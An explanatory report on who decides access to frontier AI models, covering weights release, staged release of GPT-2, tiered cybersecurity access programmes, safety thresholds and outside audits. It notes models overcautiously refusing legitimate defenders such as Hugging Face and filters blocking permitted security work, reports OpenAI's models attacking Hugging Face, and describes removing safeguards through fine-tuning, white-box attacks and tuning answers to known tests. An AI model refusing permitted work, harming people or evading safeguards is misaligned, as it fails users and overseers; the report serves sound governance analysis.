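# Governing access to frontier AI models and their release

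## Release options and who can decide them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A small number of companies build most of these models, and the developer currently usually decides who may use each one, for which purposes and from what date. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about whether developers should make these decisions. Much of the disagreement arises because a developer can stop offering a model as an online service but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

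A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The model uses them to process inputs and generate outputs (Bengio and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Anyone who has the file of weights and large enough computers can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so other people can use the model only through a service such as a chat page. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call these models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such releases leave out the training data and the training software. Outsiders can therefore run and change the models but can't rebuild them from scratch.

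The most capable models are mostly closed. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that closed models led open ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

### Why a developer can withdraw a service but not a download

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information, a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does useful work on a suitable computer. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. The user's request goes to the developer's servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. He calls the arrangement structured access because people use the model through an interface that the developer controls, and the developer can therefore limit, monitor and withdraw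 that use.

When a developer hosts a model, every request passes through its machines, so it can act on any request. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, cap the number of requests, spot unusual activity, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses these powers over that copy. The new holder can train the model further, remove its refusals, connect it to other software and pass the result on without the developer's consent or knowledge.

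Withholding one component of a release does not restore the developer's control over how people use the model. Shevlane cites DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because the chatbot's output was often offensive. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction, so the researchers could not allow only the good uses.

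Withdrawing a hosted model does not take back answers that users already have, and it fails if someone has stolen the weights. Hosting also does not guarantee that safeguards stay intact. Toh and Jain cite work in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service that its developer sold. Unlike a developer that has released its weights, however, a host can detect such an attack and end the customer's access.

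A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can undo the release, an asymmetry that Tse and colleagues treat as a defining feature of open weights. Waiting therefore preserves both options, but it forgoes whatever good the open model would have done in the meantime. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects become visible only when it is too late to reverse them. A developer that hosts its model can still restrict or end access after harm appears.

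### The range of release options

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) draws on five years of releases to replace the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. It treats gating, or selecting who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can add to a hosted or downloadable model. Staged release describes the timing of access more than the kind of access. Sorting the levels by what the developer can take back leaves five options.

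| Option | What the user can do | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Outsiders can do nothing, and may not know that the model exists | Everything |
| Chosen partners | Approved testers or firms send requests to a hosted model, under agreed terms | Each partner's access |
| Public service | Anyone who meets the terms can send requests; through a programming interface, customers can build the model into their own software and sometimes train it further on the developer's servers | Single accounts, single capabilities or the whole service |
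| Gated download | Approved recipients hold the file and can study, run and alter it | Future downloads only; a licence gives grounds to sue over copies already made |
| Open download | Anyone can study, run, alter and pass on the model | Its own hosting of the file; every existing copy remains |

A fully open release goes one step beyond open download and adds the training data and code.

Two of Solaiman's cases show how much the form of release matters. Meta released a public demo of its language model Galactica and took it down within three days, after users pointed to risks such as disinformation. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

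Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the point of no return where weights become publicly available. Solaiman's remarks on gating suggest that a developer can lose control a little earlier, when it shares the weights with approved recipients. The developer cannot see whether they send the file to colleagues, and one leak can make it available to anyone. She still considers gating a worthwhile, though unreliable, barrier. Licences help less than they seem to, because a developer that cannot observe use will seldom learn of a breach, and lawsuits are expensive.

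Restricting access to a model also has drawbacks. According to Solaiman, each step away from openness makes outside audits and research harder and leaves more decisions with a few large companies.

Users who download a model also need hardware that can run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculated in *Beyond Release* (2025) that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight high-end NVIDIA chips, which cost about $200,000 excluding servers, and that DeepSeek v3 took chips worth $256,000. Users can rent such machines instead, and some smaller models derived from DeepSeek's run on a personal computer. Hardware requirements slow the spread of large open models but give the developer no control over it.

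### GPT-2 in 2019

Solaiman found that developers tended towards openness until 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that had learned to predict the next word from the text of 8 million web pages. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce its results, but expected the delay to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

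OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI moved from withholding the model to what it called a "staged release" only in May, and the February announcement had promised only a public discussion after six months. The final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), presents the February release as the first stage of a process that OpenAI had chosen, but the earlier documents suggest that OpenAI worked out the schedule along the way.

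OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, making successively larger versions openly available for download. It could not take back a version once it was released, but it could withhold the next one. In August 2019, OpenAI said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, or a finding by a research partner, might still change its plan for the largest version. The term "staged release" now also covers giving one model to successively larger groups, with a check between stages.

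Between the stages, four universities and institutes studied the unreleased versions, under agreements that limited them to approved research and gave OpenAI 30 days to review each manuscript for safety. In November OpenAI reported what it had learned:

- Readers in a Cornell University survey gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small last step made OpenAI more willing to release.
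- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their cause.
- OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low for a detector to work alone.
- It had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The finding on misuse is based on OpenAI staff's monitoring of public forums. They saw some discussion of abuse, mostly from people with little technical skill, but Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues say they could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals. The finding also doesn't show whether the delay prevented any misuse. They also note that it was still hard to get consistently convincing messages from models like GPT-2 without close human supervision, so abusers may have had little use for it.

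Other developers were catching up. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and students at Brown University had published a similar one. Larger models were already public by the last stage, and OpenAI went ahead partly to complete a test case for later developers. Staging a release delays access only as long as other developers also hold back. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in August 2025, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

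OpenAI had also picked its own examiners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) warns that auditors chosen this way may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results, and proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets access first.

### Decision points in a model's life

GPT-2 had few stages, all of them about publication. A present-day developer, or an authority placed over it, can stop, limit or proceed at more points than that:

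1. Before training, the developer chooses the model's size and its data. Tse and colleagues count the removal of hazardous material from the data among the most durable protections available, because later users cannot reawaken an ability that the model never acquired.
2. After training, the developer tests for dangerous capabilities. If it may publish the weights, it also has to test what a skilled attacker could make of the model by training it further.
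3. The company starts to use the model itself. Outsiders know far less about how companies take this decision than about external releases, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).
4. Chosen partners get access.
5. The public service opens, with some set of capabilities and safeguards.
6. While the service runs, the developer adds tools, retrains the model or changes the terms of access. Tse and colleagues want fresh tests of the affected parts after each material change.
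7. Approved users may download the weights.
8. Anyone may download them. From here on, a newly discovered danger leaves the developer only with indirect measures, such as warnings and cooperation with the platforms that host copies.

Developers skip or merge some of these points. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, went through several. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners examined it first, broader access and a programming interface followed, and the weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.3, co-wrote the framework containing this account, so the developer is describing its own conduct.

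### Five answers to the question of who decides

The developer doesn't have to control any of these points. Shevlane notes that a company could hand decisions about access to another body, or a government could regulate them. Toh and Jain compare three arrangements. They find that self-assessment by developers is fast but unverified, and that thresholds set in law are authoritative but slow and coarse. They prefer the third, an independent body that certifies models. Two further options are to remove the gatekeeper or to limit its discretion.

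Under developer control, the company that built the model decides who may use it and how. Supporters of outside auditing want independent examiners to check the model and the company's claims about it. Licensing makes an activity, such as releasing a frontier model, unlawful until a public authority has approved it. With open release, anyone may download the weights, so no one decides who gets access. Under a duty to serve, the developer keeps the model but must by law accept customers on fair terms.

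| Pair | Question on which they part |
|---|---|
| Developer control and auditing | Will a company act on bad test results if nobody outside can see them? |
| Developer control and licensing | Should an authority be able to forbid a release that the developer thinks safe? |
| Developer control and open release | Do restrictions stop enough harm, for long enough, to justify what they deny to honest users? |
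| Developer control and duty to serve | May a company turn away a lawful customer for reasons of its own? |
| Auditing and licensing | Is an expert finding enough, or must somebody have the power to say no? |
| Auditing and open release | Do a few examiners with deep access find more than a crowd with the weights? |
| Auditing and duty to serve | Is the greater danger an unsafe model or an arbitrary refusal? |
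| Licensing and open release | Can a state keep weights from spreading when developers abroad publish theirs? |
| Licensing and duty to serve | Should the law chiefly hold access back or chiefly guarantee it? |
| Open release and duty to serve | Does independence from the developer require the file, or is a right to the service sufficient? |

### A test for historical comparisons

Advocates of licensing often cite nuclear power, aircraft and medicines as precedents, while advocates of open release often cite encryption and open-source software. A general likeness between AI and one of these technologies proves little. A better test is to identify the mechanism that made the earlier regime work and check whether the same mechanism exists for AI models.

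Shevlane's comparison between AI models and DNA synthesis illustrates the test. Some laboratories print DNA to order, and they screen orders to keep customers from obtaining the makings of a biological weapon. The screening works because customers have to go through someone who owns a printing machine. It becomes less effective as the machines spread, and some biologists now want manufacturers to build locks into them. A closed model can be controlled in the same way as DNA orders, since every request passes through the developer's servers. Order screening is not a precedent for downloaded weights, because people can run them without going through the developer.

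## Developer control through restricted and tiered access

The case for leaving access decisions to the developer is that it tests the model before any outsider sees it and runs the servers. It can therefore grant or refuse access to each customer and reverse the decision the same day. A regulator would have to learn from the developer what the model can do, then depend on the developer to carry out its orders. A developer can also restrict a dangerous capability within days of discovering it, while a legislature may need years.

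In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI applied this approach, mainly to cybersecurity. Each offers a public service with tight safeguards (measures that refuse, filter or detect harmful use) and a trusted-access programme that gives vetted users capabilities the public doesn't get.

### Shevlane's argument for structured access

The reasoning behind such programmes predates them. Shevlane starts from the fact that the same AI capability can often be used for both good and bad ends. A developer therefore wants to allow some uses of a model and prevent others, which it can do through what he calls use controls. Some are part of the software, such as training that leaves out a dangerous skill or a filter that checks the model's answers. Others are procedural and govern who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want people to diagnose patients with its language model could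 remove medical text from the training data, but that would also make the model worse for medical students. It could instead vet its users and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis.

Controls on use fail if the user can alter the model, as anyone with the weights can. Someone who also has the training code and data can repeat the training without the safety measures. The developer therefore also needs controls on modification and reproduction. The basic ones are keeping the weights and training code private and protecting them from theft. The developer must also watch for users who collect the model's answers in bulk and train a copy on them.

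Shevlane considers whether these controls could work on a model that runs on the user's own computer. One experimental method makes a model so sensitive to changes in its weights that further training ruins it. Another encrypts the weights so that the model performs well only for someone with a secret key. A licence that expires could also let the developer end access. Shevlane calls this approach "an uphill struggle", but accepts it for products that cannot rely on an internet connection, such as self-driving cars.

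The developer can enforce both kinds of control when the model runs on its own servers. Shevlane's main example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered as a hosted service. OpenAI treated some uses, such as extracting keywords, as generally safe. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. As the host, it could enforce these rules and change them over time. Limiting the number of requests also makes it harder to copy a model from its answers.

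A developer that hosts its model can still provide some of the benefits of openness. A customer can propose further training, which the developer checks and then carries out. A researcher can submit a tool for studying the model's inner workings, and the developer can run it and send back the results.

Shevlane's argument shows why someone should control the interface, but not why that should be the developer.

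### A head start for defenders

In cybersecurity, it also matters who gets access first, because a model that finds software flaws can help maintainers repair them or criminals exploit them. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposes "differential access", which means shaping access to such capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers.

*Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, a report published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes approaches to access that vary with how dangerous a capability is. Developers should promote lower-risk capabilities through open access and encourage important defenders to adopt them. For medium-risk capabilities, they should control distribution and serve certain defenders first. More dangerous capabilities call for stricter limits. The report also guides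 developers through testing capabilities, selecting defenders, writing company policy and building technical controls.

Differential access works only if the developer can tell defenders from attackers. Defenders must also repair their software before attackers obtain a similar model.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this strategy on 7 April 2026, when it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Within a few weeks the company had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line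 of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic reported both flaws, and the maintainers fixed them.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Partners agreed to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to share what they could with one another.

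Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some that work in power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards.

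The 10,000 figure comes from Anthropic and counts flaws found, not flaws fixed. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that attackers with AI would probably overwhelm organisations in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than defenders can patch them. In Lawfare, contributors to the IAPS report write that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. A large software company can assign engineers to thousands of findings, but a volunteer who maintains a free program often can't, so early access does little for that volunteer if it only produces a longer list of flaws.

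### Public Fable and restricted Mythos

According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), on 9 June Anthropic divided its Mythos class of models into Claude Fable 5, which is available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to users of the restricted programme. Fable's protections redirect some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company had set these limits conservatively, so they would also catch some legitimate security work.

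A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level cyber capabilities to everyone. Fable avoided the problem with filters that block dual-use cyber work, which can serve attack as well as defence, without distinguishing honest members of the public from malicious ones.

Anthropic introduced another form of access in August, after a US government directive had interrupted access to both models in June. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argued that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to the model and can steer it towards harm. A user who receives only a finished product, such as a patch or a security alert, has much less opportunity to misuse the model. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security,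 which scans a customer's code and returns each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix. The customer cannot ask the model to write an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a flaw), and a person must approve every patch. Detailed findings could still help someone attack a program, but the service is meant for code that the customer owns. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

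### From application to withdrawal

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to cover its most capable models and announced that Glasswing members would move into the top tier. According to the October version of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), existing members keep their current models under their old terms without new approval. Anthropic chose Glasswing's initial partners, but anyone who meets published conditions can apply to its successor.

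| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, building attack tools and exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
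| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

A later version of the page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), sets out the application conditions. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently. A testing firm can point to a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every Specialized Access application.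 These applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what work they can't do with Red Team Access.

The terms then limit what approved users may do. Access covers only an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure unless Anthropic separately approves a service for clients. Every tier bans extortion, election interference, physical damage and mass destruction of data. The two higher tiers require background checks, login methods that resist phishing and devices the organisation controls, so that outsiders can't easily take over an approved account.

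Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so Anthropic's biology safeguards still apply. Anthropic warns that its filters may still block some permitted security work. It also stores members' data to look for misuse, although organisations already exempt from data storage can stay exempt. Monitoring needs support from whoever hosts the model. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service can't yet join, because Bedrock does not let Anthropic staff review automated warnings.

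Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Those models still refuse much advanced work because of their training. Daybreak Red therefore offers models trained specially for security research, starting in August 2026 with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

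OpenAI measured the difference on a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its main model at the time, completed 1.5% of them with the public filters and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters barely raised the completion rate, so the model's own refusals blocked most of these requests. A developer that wants to serve advanced researchers may therefore have to train a separate, more permissive model, which would do more harm if misused or stolen.

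OpenAI controls access with identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* bars members from sharing or selling their access and lets them test other people's systems only with explicit authorisation. From September 2026, individual members also had to log in with a hardware security key.

The identity check can be light. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes how Max Justicz, a robotics executive with a hobbyist's interest in security, joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. He used GPT-5.6 Sol to examine code in which he had once found a bug, and within two hours it found a severe flaw that could let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a popular operating system. He reported the flaw and the maintainers fixed it. A stricter programme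 might have excluded Justicz and missed the flaw, but a licence photo identifies applicants without showing what they intend to do. Both companies accept more risk at this level to reach more defenders, and rely on monitoring to catch the people whom vetting misses.

### Capability thresholds as release rules

Developers justify tighter restrictions on some models with safety frameworks, which are published rules on the protections that a dangerous capability requires before use or release. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. It uses levels such as High and Critical, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the definition of Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

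- It can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first model at this level. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

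When a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must add safeguards during development and before release until it judges that they sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It can then release the model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks while it worked on these safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with banned cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI then planned a general release with strict limits on cybersecurity. A small group of testers would get the advanced features first, and Daybreak Blue members would get them later.

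In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical but trained to do the work that Astra refuses. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test of remote attacks, while Astra refused all of them even under Daybreak Blue. Only selected Daybreak Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber at first. OpenAI matched access to each model's safeguards, so two models at the same threshold reached very different groups of users.

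A framework makes a company's decisions more predictable and gives critics a written standard to hold it to. However, the company also defines the threshold, runs the tests, decides whether its safeguards are sufficient and can rewrite the framework.

### Accountability for choosing who gets access

Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI kingmakers because they now decide which security companies and researchers can use the best tools. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Outsiders often can't judge these decisions because they don't know who received access. OpenAI said the testers of Astra's full cyber capabilities included the US government but declined to name the other organisations (Forlini, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026).

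A developer's terms can also determine who learns about a flaw. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its rules in May to let Glasswing partners share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, instead of keeping them within the programme.

These choices have international effects. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had received Mythos and that both companies had offered the EU access, but that the rest of the world was excluded. Anthropic's criteria for refusing an applicant help to explain such gaps. The company considers the applicant's legal environment and the risks that the capability could be diverted or that the applicant could be forced to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Governments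 usually make such judgements when they control exports.

Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers. Among other replies, he argues that governments can set the rules that developers enforce, just as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also suggests a central platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use what. He thereby accepts the objection's main point, since developers would answer to somebody else. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by suggesting that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt go further. They want the US government to lead because they find the companies' programmes important but limited in scope.

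Shevlane's second reply is that giving everyone the model would not spread power in the way critics hope. Each user would gain the freedom to use the technology, but no say in how others use it. He adds that people who already have power often benefit most from a new tool. Employers can use AI to monitor their staff, for example, but employees can't use the same system to monitor their employers. This is a good reply to someone who wants AI under democratic control, but a weaker one to a hospital that Anthropic has turned away, because the hospital wants to protect its own computers and does not need a say over anyone else's.

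The companies' best practical answer is that they keep admitting more people. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations in April to about 200 in June, and opened its lowest tier to individuals in October. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists users at NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. But most of these users belong to allies of the United States, and nobody outside the companies can overturn a refusal.

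### Commercial interest

Restrictions that keep a capability from attackers also make it scarce, and the developer sells it. Axios says that selective access gives Anthropic and OpenAI "the best of both worlds", since they can limit dangerous capabilities and still make money from them as they consider going public. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream. Anthropic has a sound safety reason to deliver Mythos through Claude Security, but doing so also steers customers towards another Anthropic product. Commercial interest can also lead a company to relax its vetting for a large customer or refuse to serve a competitor.

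The companies can cite money they have given up. Anthropic offered the $100 million in credits, donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and later added a fund of $35 million in credits. Fernholz reports that OpenAI announced a $1 billion initiative to support Daybreak members who protect critical infrastructure. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help, according to its *Daybreak for frontline defenders*. But credits cost a company less than their face value, because it pays only to run the model, and they introduce possible customers to the product. The delays to Astra are better evidence that a company gave up money, because OpenAI put off sales of its most capable model for weeks without any such benefit.

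A developer that is too cautious can also lose business. After OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its defence, but they refused, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to stop refusing legitimate defenders, but a weaker one when the defender is small, poor or has no alternative.

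## Outside evaluators and auditors

Developers test their models against their own thresholds, so the public usually has to trust their claim that the safeguards are good enough for release. Supporters of outside auditing would leave the release decision with the developer, but only if independent examiners can check the evidence behind it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information would not be enough, because some details have to stay secret and many others mean little to non-experts. Companies in other industries already solve this problem by opening their books to financial auditors and their products to testing laboratories, which see confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

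Outside checks are useful even if developers don't lie. A careful company and a careless one can publish the same reassuring statement, and customers, insurers and investors can't tell them apart. An outside check lets the careful company prove its claim. It can also improve the company's decisions, since managers who expect an outsider to read their records have more reason to follow their own rules.

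Outside auditors cannot forbid a release. They depend on others, such as a board, a customer or a court, to act on what they report. The quality of their reports is also limited by the access they are given.

### What each kind of access can establish

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access, which an examiner can combine.

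| Access | What the examiner gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends requests and reads the answers | That a failure exists, once a request triggers it | Whether an untried request would cause a failure |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | More failures for the same effort | Most of the model's inner workings |
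| White-box | Has full use of the weights and can train the model further | Whether strong attacks or more training bring out hidden abilities | How the company built the model and why it made its choices |
| Outside-the-box | Reads code, documents, training data and the company's own test results | Where a problem came from and how the company responded | How the model behaves, unless the examiner can also test it |

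An examiner with black-box access can try only a tiny share of the possible requests. If the examiner asks for help with an attack and gets a refusal, they can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

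White-box access allows much stronger attacks. A program can calculate which changes to a request make the model more likely to fail, while a black-box tester has to guess. These requests often look like gibberish, so people are unlikely to think of them. Examiners can also train the model further to look for abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety measures.

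Access to a model's inner workings can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model changes its answers to suit conservative or liberal users. An auditor with black-box access can only look for differences in the answers, while one with white-box access can also check whether the model's internal calculations represent the user's politics. If they don't, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers on that basis. Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are imperfect.

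*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any audit. Such tests are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, show how the system behaves in practice and carry less risk of a leak. The two papers are compatible, because an examiner judging a public service needs to test the complete service as users will meet it, while one judging what would happen after a theft or an open release also needs the weights.

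Developers also have a real security reason to limit access, because an examiner might leak the weights. To reduce that risk, Casper and colleagues suggest running the examiner's tests on the developer's servers (structured access), having the examiner work in a secure room, or binding the examiner by contract, as companies do with their financial auditors.

### Assurance levels

Readers of an audit report should be able to see how far to trust it, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on that information and examine the whole organisation, including its computer security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

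Level 1 audits correspond to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend them for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would require auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on company statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, because neither the technical methods nor the organisations exist.

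No audit yet reaches the upper levels, so a company that set out to hide a dangerous result from its auditors might succeed. Today's audits therefore work best on developers that are careless or overoptimistic.

### Three arrangements compared

Outside examination currently takes three main forms. Government institutes test models before release, embedded evaluators work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and records, and some laws require or will require audits.

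| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | What the examiner sees | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by US and UK institutes | Taxpayers | The government, but the developer decides whether to submit a model | Models, some of them unreleased | What the institute or the developer discloses |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, or the evaluator from its own funds | The developer | Internal systems and staff, within agreed limits | The evaluator's findings, minus redactions |
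| Audits required by law | Usually the audited company | Usually the audited company, subject to rules on conflicts of interest | The records that the law covers | Whatever the law requires |

### Testing by government institutes

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that developers submit voluntarily. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* reports that CAISI reached agreements in 2026 with Google, Microsoft and xAI that cover risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. OpenAI also gave the government GPT-5.5 for national security testing before releasing it publicly. The UK's AI Security Institute, which received Anthropic's Mythos, also depends on developers' cooperation.

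Government testers don't depend on fees from developers, and they can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and foreign attackers that private examiners lack. But the public sees little of their work. CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by the time of the new agreements, including some of unreleased models. Officials did not say which models they had tested, so outsiders can't check whether a bad result ever delayed a release.

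An earlier American scheme gave developers even more control over the results. In February 2025 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, chose the private company Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could take tests that the company and the institute designed together, then choose whether to share their results with the government. Scale AI argued that private testing would save governments the cost of building their own facilities, but the scheme also allowed developers to withhold poor results.

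### METR at Anthropic

Tests before release also miss what a company does with a model internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that developers give evaluators employee-like access, so that they can examine how the company monitors its AI agents, limits the agents' permissions and checks whether models behave as intended. It also recommends that these assessments run continuously and produce detailed public reports at least every quarter.

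In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised employee-level access too. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who say that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

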